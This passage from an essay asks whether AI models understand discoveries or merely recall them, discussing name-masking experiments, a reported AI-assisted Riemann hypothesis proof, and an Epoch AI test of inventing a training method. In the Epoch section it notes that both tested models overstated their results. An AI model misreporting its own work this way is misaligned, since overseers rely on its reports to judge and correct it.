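An easier experiment uses a model that has already learned about the discovery, but disguises the discovery in the test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs of explanations came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. The researchers made up two more pairs as controls. The model judged each pair 12 times, making 60 judgments in all, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

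The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names showing, and 48 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one. Accuracy changed little, to 53 per cent, when they also hid the statistics showing how well each explanation fitted the data. They conclude that, on these episodes, the model seemed to be recalling history rather than judging the explanations.

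Relativity was the exception, at 100 per cent throughout. The formula 1/√(1 − v²), which governs how moving clocks slow down, is recognisable even when its parts are renamed, so renaming did not remove the answer. The 48 per cent average combines a perfect score on relativity with about 35 per cent on the other four pairs.

The made-up controls raise a doubt about the conclusion. The model's score on them fell from 83 to 25 per cent when the names were removed, although the answers were not in any history book. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what each quantity was. A physicist would also find it harder to judge a theory if mass and velocity were replaced by meaningless labels. The experiment, which used few trials and a fairly small model, shows that names matter a great deal, but not that recall is the only reason.

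### Results that nobody could have told the model

When an answer does not yet exist, there is nothing to remove. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

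Nobody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have recalled a proof, and a system that only looked up its answers, like the table adder, could not have contributed. Claude's share of the work is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can also tell little from a proof's correctness about how it was found, as with the isosceles triangle proof from Gelernter's program. But a search that succeeded where mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years must have been well guided, by Alpöge, Claude or both.

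*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test closer to the deletion experiments. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

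These models were far stronger than the ones Zhao and colleagues tested and had never seen the answer, so neither small size nor damage from unlearning explains the failure. But the test covered only one method, and a team of people who didn't know it might also have failed. The contrast with the Riemann hypothesis may arise partly because a computer can find a faulty step in a proof at once, while a researcher can judge a new training method only by running slow and expensive experiments.

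### Does discovery ask too much?

Someone who could not have found the domino proof may still understand it, and the same is true of algorithms. Mathematicians multiplied matrices in the ordinary way for more than a century before Strassen found his seven products, so a model that fails to rediscover them may still be able to understand them.

The objection is sound, but it weakens only the evidence from failure. A system that rebuilds a lost algorithm from what it still knows has shown more than exams usually require, provided the deletion was thorough. Failure is stronger evidence against understanding when a learner who understands the subject could be expected to succeed. Failing to rebuild Strassen's algorithm without hints is very weak evidence. Failing to rebuild Dijkstra's, where one short hint nearly completes the method, is somewhat stronger. But Zhao and colleagues did not give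 the tasks to people who had never learned the algorithms, so nobody knows how often such people would succeed.

A test of understanding could also ask for less than discovery. It could show a model the seven products and ask why seven are enough, or change a sign in one of them and ask which quarters of the answer would be wrong. For example, changing B₁₂ − B₂₂ to B₁₂ + B₂₂ would leave an extra 2A₁₁B₂₂ in the top right quarter. The bottom right quarter uses the same product, so it would also be wrong, but the two left quarters would still be right. A student who understood the method could work this out even if they could not have invented it.
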